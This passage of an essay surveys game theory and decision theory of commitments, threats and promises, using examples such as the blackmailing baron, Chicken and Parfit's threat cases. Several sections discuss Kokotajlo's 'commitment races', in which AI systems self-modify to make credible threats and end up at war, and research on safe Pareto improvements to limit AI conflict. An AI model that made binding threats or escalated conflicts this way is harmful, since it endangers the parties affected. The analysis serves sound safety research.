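*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) proposes a remedy for such problems. Players commit to programs that reveal private information only if the other program's code guarantees that the information won't be abused. The defender's program could hand over the plans only to a program that must offer 65 to any defender it finds to be strong. A strong defender then gets 65 instead of 60, and the challenger gets 35 instead of nothing. A defender that reveals nothing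 must be weak, so the challenger can safely offer it very little, and nobody fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. It gives conditions under which the players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, whatever their private information. But the devices must let the defender be certain of the challenger's program before revealing its plans, because it can't take them back. They must also let the defender prove its strength instead of merely asserting it.

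### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) covers games in which the counterpart chooses whether to observe the other player. It can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other player, learn what that player is about to do and respond. The other player knows the counterpart can do this, but not whether it has.

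The desert driver example shows how simulation can help both sides. Suppose the hitchhiker is a program whose choice to pay $100 in town or not is already fixed. The ride is worth $1,000 to the hitchhiker and costs the driver $20, and the driver can run the program for $1. In one equilibrium, the hitchhiker pays 95 percent of the time, and the driver runs a simulation one time in ten and otherwise gives the ride without checking. If he drove everyone without checking, he would waste $20 on one passenger in twenty, an average of $1, which is the same as the cost of a simulation. The hitchhiker gains $900 on average and the driver gains $75. If the driver could not simulate, neither would gain anything.

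Kovařík and his colleagues prove that simulation makes such improvements possible whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. But the old outcome, in which hitchhikers never pay and drivers never stop, is still an equilibrium, since no driver would spend $1 to confirm what he already believes. As with Várdy's follower, checking can't eliminate cheating, because nobody would check if nobody cheated.

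The ability to simulate a counterpart can leave both players worse off. Suppose a man can either hide a coin in one hand for a woman to guess, or decline to play. If she guesses right, she wins $4 and he loses $2. If she guesses wrong, he wins $4 and she gets nothing. When she can only guess, he plays, and she averages $2 and he averages $1. Now suppose she can also pay ten cents to simulate him and learn which hand he will choose. If he always played, she would always simulate, and he would always lose. In equilibrium he plays only one time in twenty, and the averages fall to about ten cents for her and nothing for him.

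## Which side commits first

The man with the coin usually declines to play because he knows what the woman could do to him. The baron might likewise leave the countess alone if he knew she would never pay. That would fit the claim, made in the 2010 dispute under *The Blackmail Equation*, that whoever precommits first wins.

### A countess who never pays

Suppose the countess has sworn never to pay a blackmailer, and the baron knows before he chooses his policy that she will keep her oath. The payoffs and his four policies are the same as before. The table gives his payoff first.

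| Baron's policy | She decides after learning his policy | He decides knowing she never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Only the last row is different. The threat that used to gain him 10 now loses him 100, so he picks one of the two policies under which he stays quiet if the countess refuses, and she keeps her money.

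The oath can even protect women who haven't sworn it. The threat is worth making only if the chance of a refusal is below one in eleven, so if one countess in ten had sworn the oath and the baron couldn't tell which ones, he would do best to threaten none of them.

Swearing is riskier if he may already have sent his letter to the messenger, because if he has, the oath makes her lose 100 instead of 10. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that he has already bound himself, the oath makes sense only if there is more than a 45% chance that he would otherwise bind himself later.

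The commenter who said that the first to precommit wins also argued that the two sides can't both commit if everyone's precommitments are public. If the baron made the threat, that would show that the countess hadn't precommitted. But this requires news to travel instantly. If he instructs the messenger on Monday and she swears her oath on Tuesday, before hearing about it, both commitments stand and the baron and the countess each lose 100.

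### The superior epistemic vantage

Armstrong attributes the baron's original success to a "superior epistemic vantage", a term borrowed from Yudkowsky. One side has this vantage if it chooses its policy by considering how the other side would respond, while the other side treats that policy as fixed. The baron considers how the countess would respond to each of his four policies, while she considers only whether to pay, given the policy he has.

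At most one side can have the advantage over the other. If the baron is right that his target takes his policy as fixed, she isn't choosing her policy to influence his, and the same holds in reverse. Armstrong imagines both trying anyway. The baron announces that he will tell everyone if she refuses to pay or tries to stop him from blackmailing her, and she announces that she will never pay if he blackmails her.

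Neither the countess nor the baron can cover every possibility by adding more conditions, because the other can always respond with a longer list of policies. The countess starts with two moves and the baron with four policies. If she could choose a move in response to each of his policies, she would have 2⁴, or 16, policies. If he could then choose one of his four in response to each of hers, he would have 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion. A commenter similarly pointed out that there are more possible tables of responses to every program than there are programs, so some of those tables don't belong to any program.

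The name "epistemic vantage" is a little misleading, because the countess doesn't have to know less than the baron. She can read his code, and Armstrong allows her to speculate about what else he might have done, provided both know that her speculations won't affect her choice. One commenter suggested that the baron's advantage was instrumental rather than epistemic. That seems right, since she will pay whenever paying is her better move. The side with more computing power doesn't necessarily have the vantage either. In Newcomb's problem, the agent that could simulate its predictor ended up with an empty box.

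Armstrong says the predictor has the superior position in the ordinary version of that problem, because the agent has to accept the predictor's rule for filling the box and choose accordingly. He also gives the countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who may have the superior position over the baron. The archduke will shoot the baron if the baron adopts either "blackmail" or "blabbermouth". The baron takes this as given and leaves the countess alone.

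Another commenter thought the archduke needed no special vantage point and only had to make revealing the affair unacceptable to the baron. The countess would have to know about this, or she would still pay. But if the baron can bind himself to anything, as Armstrong assumes, he can commit to revealing the affair even if he will be shot for it, just as he can commit to burning his palace. The archduke does better to punish the baron for adopting the blackmail policy than for revealing the affair, because a baron who adopts the policy never expects to reveal anything.

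### What "first" means

The baron reveals or keeps quiet after the countess has acted, but he wins because his policy comes before her decision in another sense. FAWS explained that precommitting first means making the other party learn of your commitment before they can commit. By this standard, the baron's letter on Monday didn't commit him first, because the countess hadn't heard of it when she swore her oath on Tuesday. She could also protect herself by going somewhere no message could reach her, as long as the baron knew she had gone.

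The sceptic in the exchange argued that commitments have no order, because an agent's code already determines how it would respond to learning of other people's commitments, and may lead it to ignore some of them. On this view the baron and the countess are like two submitted programs, neither of which gains an advantage from being older. Even if timing is irrelevant, the argument doesn't determine who ends up with the money, because blackmail followed by payment and silence paired with a policy of refusal are both still Nash equilibria.

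One side may also come first in the order of reasoning, because the other side's choice depends on a conclusion about it. Real agents need time to reach such conclusions, even about themselves. One participant thought timing mattered because the baron can't be certain of his threat until he has worked out what he would do.

A baron could therefore lose to a countess who can predict her own behaviour sooner. Suppose he needs an hour to compare his policies and make sure that he would carry out the best one, while she needs a minute to be sure that she would never pay. If each announces a commitment as soon as they are certain of it, he hears hers 59 minutes before he is ready to make his threat. This favours simple policies, since "never pay" is much quicker to work out than a policy with a separate response for every occasion.

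His slowness matters less if she can predict his decision. If she has a faster computer, she could discover that he will reveal the affair before he has finished deciding, and she would then know of his commitment before her oath was ready.

### When both drivers throw away the wheel

The game of Chicken shows what can happen when neither side learns of the other's commitment in time. Suppose each driver decides at the start whether to throw away the steering wheel, without seeing what the other does. A driver who keeps the wheel will swerve after seeing that the other driver has thrown theirs away. If both keep their wheels, both swerve.

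| | Other keeps the wheel | Other throws it away |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the wheel | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Throw it away | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If each driver thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other will throw the wheel away, throwing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, on average. Keeping the wheel is worth −0.5. Both therefore throw and get −100. Their arithmetic is correct, but each badly underestimated the chance that the other would throw.

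A driver does better by throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver's chance of doing the same is below one in ten. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each throws out the wheel one time in ten. They crash in one game in a hundred on average, and each driver's average payoff is −1.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could become a general problem for agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options through bad behaviour. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

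An agent like this gains by committing before it learns what others have committed to, because once it learns, it will yield. It can also learn by reasoning. If the countess works out that the baron is bound to threaten her, she may be as ready to pay as if he had already told her. In *The Commitment Races problem*, "first" therefore refers to the order in which each agent learns and chooses, not to clock time. This pushes agents to commit while they still know little about each other, which is also when they are most likely to commit to something foolish.

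Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Two standards of fairness can easily conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 acres, each acre is worth 1 to whoever farms it, and Bob can farm at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for Ann and 50 for Bob. That fraction is two-thirds, so she gets about 66.7 acres and he gets about 33.3. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution,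 they demand about 116.7 acres in total, and each regards the other as a bully for demanding more than a fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresaw this would each gain by committing early, although they would benefit collectively from learning more first. People rarely fight such wars today, and they can't always bind themselves to a threat. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but couldn't commit to it. He thinks AI systems might find it easier to bind themselves, since they could alter their own code, and easier to prove that they had done so.

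Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and his argument depends on many agents being willing to yield to those who commit first. In the Chicken game, an agent that expects more than one driver in ten to be already committed does better to keep its steering wheel so that it can still swerve. A race is most dangerous among agents that wrongly expect everyone else to yield.

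*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI [artificial superintelligence] can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Not simulating the other side may keep an agent from giving in, but the agent still won't know whether the other side can back down.

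### Refusing threats

In the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, Yudkowsky suggested that agents should respond to offers and not to threats. Another participant cited Parfit's discussion of "threat-ignorers" and reported that Parfit favours ignoring threats and keeping promises among transparent people. A baron who makes threats only when he expects to gain from them won't threaten a countess known to follow this policy, and she can still make deals with him, such as buying a horse.

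She does have to tell threats from offers. Suppose the baron has written his memoirs and proposes to leave out a chapter for 10. If he would have published the chapter anyway, this is an offer. If he wrote it only to be paid for removing it, this is a threat. FAWS proposed that she give in only to blackmailers who would have gone ahead even if she were certain to refuse, and who hadn't been deliberately made that way. This test is sensible, but she would need to know a lot about the baron's history to apply it.

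The policy's main weakness is that it deters only people who learn of it before they commit. A baron who wrongly expected her to pay may already have sent his letter. He could also resolve to punish every refusal, whatever she had sworn, for the same reason that she resolved never to pay. Her policy then still protects her from exploitation, but her affair can end up in the newspapers.

A softer version of the policy reduces the damage. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and one of them thinks $50 each is fair. If the other demands $80, she accepts with a probability just under 5/8. He averages just under $50, so he gains nothing by asking for more. If he demands only $52, she accepts about 96 percent of the time, and the disagreement costs them little. But if each sincerely believes their own fair share is $60, and he demands $60, she will turn him down a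 little over a third of the time, leaving both with nothing even though neither was trying to bully the other.

### Making commitments conditional

The drivers could avoid the crash by committing to policies that respond to each other. In a program game, both could submit a version of Tennenholtz's identical-copy program that swerves if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise goes straight. If one driver submitted anything else while the other kept this program, the one who switched would get −10 at best.

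This works because the programs read each other before either driver is bound to go straight. It doesn't help a driver who meets someone who has already thrown away her steering wheel. He could promise to go straight unless she has committed to do the same, but if she knows he will back down in that case, she has a reason to throw away her wheel and make sure he knows it. If he refuses to back down for that reason, he risks the crash that the condition was supposed to prevent.

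A waiting period might help. A referee could hold both commitments for a day, show each party the other's, and let either party withdraw before the commitments became binding. But unless the rules prevent it, each party would want to wait until the last minute to see whether the other withdrew. The referee also has no power over commitments that people make elsewhere.

### Choosing without updating

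One participant in the 2010 exchange proposed that whenever an agent wishes it could go back and bind itself to do something, it should simply do it. He called this "free precommitment". An updateless countess behaves this way. She can refuse the baron without having sworn an oath, because refusing is the policy she would have wanted beforehand. If he can read her policy, he won't threaten her, so she doesn't appear to need to commit before he does.

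But an updateless agent's policy is only as good as the beliefs it used to choose that policy. Suppose two updateless drivers both start 95 percent confident that the other will yield to someone who always goes straight. Given those beliefs, "go straight whatever I learn" has an expected payoff of 4.5 and "swerve if the other is committed" has an expected payoff of −0.5, so both choose the first policy. On the road, each sees that the other isn't going to yield, but follows his policy and keeps going straight. An ordinary driver who updated on what he saw would have swerved and lost only 10.

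In general, an agent faces a trade-off in letting its action depend on what it learns about others. Doing so can help it avoid crashes, but others can then steer it by what they commit to. Ignoring what it learns would prevent this, but would also keep it from correcting its mistakes. The agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on what it had learned, and the other side could still influence it.

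Defenders of updateless choice reply that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is a good answer to the charge that the agent must stay ignorant, but what the earlier self wanted still depends on its guesses about other agents. Two updateless agents with different guesses can choose incompatible policies, and nothing in the theory makes their guesses agree. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself to it.

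### Making conflict less costly

Another approach is to limit the harm when commitments do clash. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever strategies they started with.

The idea grew out of work on surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. Oesterheld later developed the more general idea formally. The countess, for example, could hire a steward to deal with blackmailers and instruct him to treat the burning of a worthless portrait exactly as he would treat the exposure of her affair. The baron can then threaten to burn the portrait, and the steward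 will pay as often as before. If the steward refuses, the baron burns the portrait, and neither the baron nor the countess loses 100.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that such changes can make conflict between AI systems less damaging without shifting bargaining power. The parties also don't have to agree about what is fair. Ann and Bob could keep their incompatible demands for land and agree only that any fight will be between champions instead of armies.

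However, people may bargain harder when conflict would do them less harm. Suppose the two drivers install barriers, so that each loses 20 in a crash instead of 100. If each still throws away the wheel one time in ten, they now average −0.2 instead of −1. But each would then gain by throwing it away more often. In the new equilibrium, each does so half the time, they crash in a quarter of their games, and they average −5. The barriers help only if both drivers behave as if they would still lose 100 in a crash. The baron, too, may make threats that he would never have risked when a refusal meant ruin for him as well.

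Finding a safe improvement can also be hard. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. For some cases, they give efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists. They prove that other cases are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large example.

Even when an improvement exists, the parties may not adopt it. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people working with them, might first lock in commitments that rule out the improvement or weaken the other side's incentive to agree to it. For example, a countess who has sworn never to let anyone negotiate for her can't hire the steward.

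## Whether to carry the commitment out

Suppose the countess refuses to pay, and the baron has no messenger, bond or steward. When he made the threat, he put the chance of a refusal at 5 percent, so he expected to gain 4.5 on average. Now he will lose 100 if he reveals the affair and nothing if he keeps quiet, and nobody else will ever know whether what he did was deliberate. He has to decide whether having been right to commit himself gives him any reason to carry out the threat.

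The hitchhiker has a similar decision to make at the cash machine. One argument for paying is that he was right to become trustworthy, and that this makes it right to act as a trustworthy person would. It is called the transfer argument here, because it transfers the rationality of a disposition to the acts that come from it:

1. It is rational for the hitchhiker to be disposed to keep his promise, because the driver would otherwise leave him in the desert.
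2. An act that expresses a rational disposition is rational.
3. Paying expresses this disposition, so it is rational to pay.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, but step 2 divided the philosophers who wrote about nuclear deterrence in the 1980s. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka and Lewis thought that whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out were logically independent questions. Dworkin sided with Gauthier, who held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

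### Gauthier's defence and his revision

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) defends keeping one's word with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and doesn't care about his neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, helping in return would take work and bring him no benefit. Both men can see this, so each harvests alone.

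Gauthier thinks the farmer is wrong about what he has reason to do. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, but it goes worse if he always does whatever serves that aim best at the time. He should instead compare whole courses of action. The best one he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. He would do even better if he gave a sincere assurance and later broke it, and he might in fact do that, but he can't plan to, because the assurance would then be insincere.

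Gauthier rejects the view that the farmer is doing as well as a rational person can, and that we shouldn't be troubled if accomplished liars do better. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that talents do, so a rational person can help his neighbour if he sees enough reason to. Gauthier concludes that if acting on what a person takes to be his reasons predictably defeats his aim, the person has the wrong account of those reasons. But he admits that no account can guarantee that acting on one's reasons always makes one's life go best.

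In 1984 Gauthier applied the same thinking to threats. He held that if forming an intention had the best expected outcome, acting on it was rational, so the baron should carry out his threat to reveal the affair. By 1994 he had abandoned this view. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes the test that replaced it. An agent should form an intention only if he expects that acting on it will leave him better off than if he had never formed it, and he should act on it only if he still expects this when the time comes.

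The hitchhiker passes the test, since he would still be in the desert if he had never intended to pay. The baron fails it, because revealing leaves him with −100 instead of the 0 he would have had without the threat. So he shouldn't reveal, and if a rational person can't intend an act he knows to be irrational, the baron can't sincerely threaten to reveal either.

MacIntosh objects that Gauthier's new test rules out excellent bets. The baron has to give up an expected gain of 4.5, and a country that could deter an attack only by threatening to retaliate has to accept the attack. The test also rules out some promises. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate with 80 percent probability if you make it certain that you will cooperate afterwards, whatever he does. With the robbers' payoffs, this commitment earns you an average of 2.4 (0.8 × 3), compared with 1 if you both defect.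 But one time in five you would have to cooperate with someone who had just cheated you, so the test rules out the commitment, a consequence Gauthier accepts.

He moved further from the usual theory in late essays described by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*. There he gives up the idea that each person should maximise his own utility. He holds instead that rational people each do their part in a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This wouldn't help the baron either, since revealing leaves him and the countess with −100 each when both could have had 0.

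### Making oneself irrational

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects step 2. He thinks it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally, and illustrates this with a case he credits to Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threatening him becomes pointless. While the drug is working, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

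Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber that the man is mad. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does. The burning and beating now achieve nothing, but they still express a disposition that was worth having. By the transfer argument, they would be rational, which is hard to believe.

Another of Parfit's cases resembles that of a countess who has sworn never to pay and receives a threat anyway. Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave, and the second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

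Whether the threat-ignorer should hand over the coconut depends on when his disposition has to be good for him. Gauthier at first required only that the threat-ignorer had good reason, when he acquired the disposition, to expect it to benefit him. On that version, he should keep the coconut and let the bomb kill him. Gauthier then required that the threat-ignorer still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. That lets him give up the coconut. But Parfit then adds to the example that the same disposition saved the man's life some years ago. In that case it has done him more good than harm, so the revised requirement also implies that he should let the bomb go off.

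Parfit suggests requiring instead that the disposition benefit the agent when he acts. This gives sensible answers in the island case, but it also means the hitchhiker need not keep his promise, because being trustworthy no longer benefits him once he is in town.

Gauthier could judge each commitment separately. The hitchhiker benefited from his promise to this driver, whereas the islander gained nothing from resolving to refuse this demand for a coconut, whatever his earlier resolves achieved. But someone who judges his resolve this way will give in to every credible threat that anyone actually makes, and if other people can see that he will, he can expect many threats.

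Parfit also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to an argument Gauthier once made. Gauthier had argued that, according to the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should replace that theory with his, because they would do better if they believed his. Kagan pointed out that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since the two contradict each other, and that if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it.

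### Changing what one wants

In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), Duncan MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theory fails even for promises. Gauthier claims that a disposition is rational if adopting it is the best bet. In the desert, the hitchhiker's best bet is to adopt a disposition to pay, but once he reaches town, it is to adopt a disposition to keep his money. By Gauthier's own standard he should then switch, and keeping the money would express a rational disposition. A perceptive driver would foresee the switch and leave him behind.

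The hitchhiker could avoid this if his disposition were impossible to change. But MacIntosh argues in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) that the hitchhiker would then pay because a mechanism in him forced him to, not because he had a reason. Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapse like this hasn't found the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks the commitments will lapse as long as the agent's desires stay the same, because those desires always favour whatever is best for him now.

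MacIntosh's remedy is to change the hitchhiker's desires. In the desert, the hitchhiker wants to live and to keep his money, and he can serve those wants by coming to care more about keeping his promise than about $100. At the cash machine, he then wants most to pay. He has no reason to go back to his old desires, because they would lead him to break a promise he now cares about. MacIntosh doesn't need step 2, because the hitchhiker is doing what he wants.

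The new desires have to be selective. If the hitchhiker came to want to give money to everyone, he would gain nothing from most of them and they would exploit him. He should come to want to repay people whose only reason for helping him is that they expect repayment. Similarly, the baron could come to want revenge on anyone who defies him, and the countess could come to care more about never giving in than about her reputation.

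MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call this bad faith, but argues that anyone who rejects it has to give an agent conflicting advice: to do whatever serves his desires, which could include having himself brainwashed into a useful intention, and also not to have that intention. Parfit accepts something close to this conflict without finding it contradictory. In such cases nobody can act rationally every time. A person either fails to acquire a useful disposition, which is irrational, or acquires it and later acts irrationally, and acquiring it is better for him.

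Changing one's desires in this way resembles the programme of self-corruption that Kavka described, and is just as hard to carry out. It also gives a baron no reason to reveal the affair if he meant to become vengeful but failed.

### Binding, resolve and policy

Causal decision theorists agree with Parfit about what to do when the time comes. The hitchhiker should keep his money, the countess should pay if she believes the threat, and the baron should keep quiet. If they regret this, they should have arranged a penalty or given up an option while it could still affect the other party. This advice helps people who have a way to bind themselves, but a stranded hitchhiker may not have one. Andreou makes a similar point about self-control in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. People who want to bind themselves may not know of a suitable device, and procrastinators may put off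 looking for one.

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Spohn argued that a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem and drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. The usual causal model begins with the agent's act. Spohn adds the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause both the act and the predictor's forecast. An agent can then compare states of mind by their effects, and the state that leads him to take one box also leads the predictor to fill that box.

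By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should be in a state of mind that persuades the driver and later leads him to go to the cash machine and pay. This works only if his state of mind in the desert determines what he does in town. If he can reconsider after the ride, keeping the money has no bad effects, so ordinary causal reasoning favours it. Spohn's argument therefore seems to assume that people can precommit just by making up their minds, which is what needed to be shown in the baron's case.

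Defenders of resolute choice say that rational people can carry out their commitments. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) describes a resolute agent as one who carries out his plan even when he would choose differently if he were starting afresh. Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. She suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, spending resources on ropes and penalties to bind themselves may be needlessly roundabout.

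A resolute hitchhiker pays because he resolved to. A countess who resolved never to pay refuses, and a baron who resolved to punish a refusal reveals the affair. He can't excuse himself by calling the refusal new information, because his plan was made for that case. A defender of resolute choice might still want to exempt him from carrying out the threat. The hitchhiker's plan saved his life, while the baron's has only left him worse off, so it is harder to explain why the baron should carry out his. Exempting him would bring back Gauthier's revised test and its problem that nobody could believe the threat.

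Updateless and functional decision theory don't require an earlier resolution, because their agents do what they would have wished to be committed to. Both kinds of agent pay at the cash machine. The countess refuses to pay if expecting a refusal would have stopped the baron from threatening her, but she pays if he threatens everyone regardless. The baron carries out his threat to reveal if making it was a good bet.

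In 2026 Schmied proposed keeping these verdicts but no longer calling them rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, while commitment theory would cover how people should make their future selves act irrationally. Schmied's hitchhiker thinks paying is obviously irrational but can't imagine himself not doing it.

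Schmied thinks that people can make the great commitment just by thinking, much as they can resolve at night to get up early, though people often break resolutions of that kind. The proposal is meant to be easier to accept than functional decision theory because it doesn't require believing that choices control the past or other realities. However, Schmied doesn't prefer it, and expects that anyone who tries to justify such choices fully will face the same metaphysical questions.

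| | Hitchhiker safely in town | Countess already threatened | Baron whose threat has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory with binding | Keeps the money, unless he arranged a large enough penalty | Pays, unless she gave up the means to | Keeps quiet, unless he arranged a large enough penalty |
| Resolute choice | Pays, if he resolved to | Refuses, if she resolved to | Reveals, if he resolved to |
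| Updateless and functional decision theory | Pays | Refuses, if the threat depended on her being likely to pay | Reveals, if the threat was a good bet |
| Commitment theory | Pays, irrationally | Refuses on the same condition, irrationally | Reveals on the same condition, irrationally |

Nobody in the table distinguishes promises from threats as sharply as Gauthier did in 1994. On an updateless view, an agent should carry out a commitment that was a good bet beforehand, whether it has succeeded or failed.

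### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which the best policy leads someone to burn to death. In Schmied's version, the last person in the universe faces two transparent boxes and must take one. The right-hand box will cover him and his living room in glitter that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb. Omega, a predictor who died long ago, put it there if and only if he expected the person to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict this person again.

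If the person's policy is to take the right-hand box, Omega almost certainly foresees this and puts the bomb in the left-hand box, and he has to clean up. If his policy is to take the left-hand box even with a bomb in it, Omega almost certainly leaves that box empty, and he neither burns nor cleans up. Even if burning to death were a billion billion times worse than cleaning up, the expected harm from this second policy would be only a millionth of the harm of cleaning up. An updateless or functional agent who weighs the outcomes this way therefore takes the left-hand box even when the bomb is visible inside.

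Many people consider this objection decisive. MacAskill holds that someone who knows for certain the outcome of each option should choose the best one, and a messy living room is clearly better than an agonising death. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called the recommendation "insane".

Defenders can reply that MacAskill's principle also applies at the cash machine. The hitchhiker is certain that he will be $100 poorer if he pays, so by this principle he should keep the money, and a driver who can read him will leave him to die. A causal decision theorist will accept that too. But people who think the hitchhiker should pay and that nobody should take the bomb have to explain why the two cases differ.

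Gauthier's revised test offers one explanation. The hitchhiker pays because he is better off than if he had never been disposed to pay. Someone about to burn to death is worse off than if he had never been disposed to take the left-hand box, so he takes the glitter instead. Omega foresees this and always plants the bomb, so a follower of Gauthier always has to clean up the glitter, a drawback most people would probably accept.

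Another reply is that a person with the policy of taking the left-hand box will almost never see a bomb. Even if he starts out thinking there is only one chance in a million that he would lose his nerve and take the glitter, seeing the bomb should make him nearly certain that he will. A bomb is almost guaranteed if he is going to lose his nerve, but has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being there if he isn't, so the odds are about a billion billion to one that he will take the glitter. This makes the case less worrying as a prediction of what will happen to such people, but it doesn't tell him which box he should take.

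Some defenders suggest that he should take the left-hand box because he is probably a simulation that Omega is running to make its forecast. If he is, his burning would spare the real person some cleaning. But Omega might have based its forecast on a personality test, in which case he is not a simulation.

### What the sides disagree on

The two sides could agree that paying is the hitchhiker's best policy and that keeping the money is his best act once he is in town. MacAskill has proposed a version of causal decision theory that evaluates acts, dispositions and rules separately. Schmied objects that this loses the simplicity of a single instruction to act as one would have precommitted to act. The transfer argument is meant to get from the evaluation of policies to the evaluation of acts. Parfit's madman example suggests that this doesn't work in general, so anyone who thinks policies should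 settle what to do needs to argue for that directly.

Anyone who judges policies also has to say what the agent knows when choosing one. The baron's threat was a good bet when he put the chance of a refusal at 5 percent. Suppose that an hour earlier, before he heard gossip that the countess was timid, he had put it at 20 percent. By that estimate, the threat would have lost him 12 on average. An updateless baron reveals the affair if he judges his policy by what he knew after the gossip, but keeps quiet if he judges it by what he knew before. Both times are earlier than the refusal, and it isn't obvious which he should use. If he goes back far enough, he has to choose without knowing anything about countesses. In cases like counterfactual mugging, he may even have to adopt a state of information that he was never in.

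The remaining disagreement is about the word "rational". Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected to Schmied that the meaning of the word matters more than making the theory palatable. Unless the simpler view that people should always do what is rational can be ruled out, he doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments.

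Whether an act is called rational can affect what people do. If Kavka is right that people can't intend what they see no reason to do, a hitchhiker who thinks paying would be irrational may be unable to promise sincerely to pay, while one who thinks it rational can just decide to pay. Parfit grants that it may be useful to believe that paying is rational. But a useful belief can be false, and people can't easily adopt a belief just because it is useful, so the hitchhiker would have to find the transfer argument convincing to get his ride.
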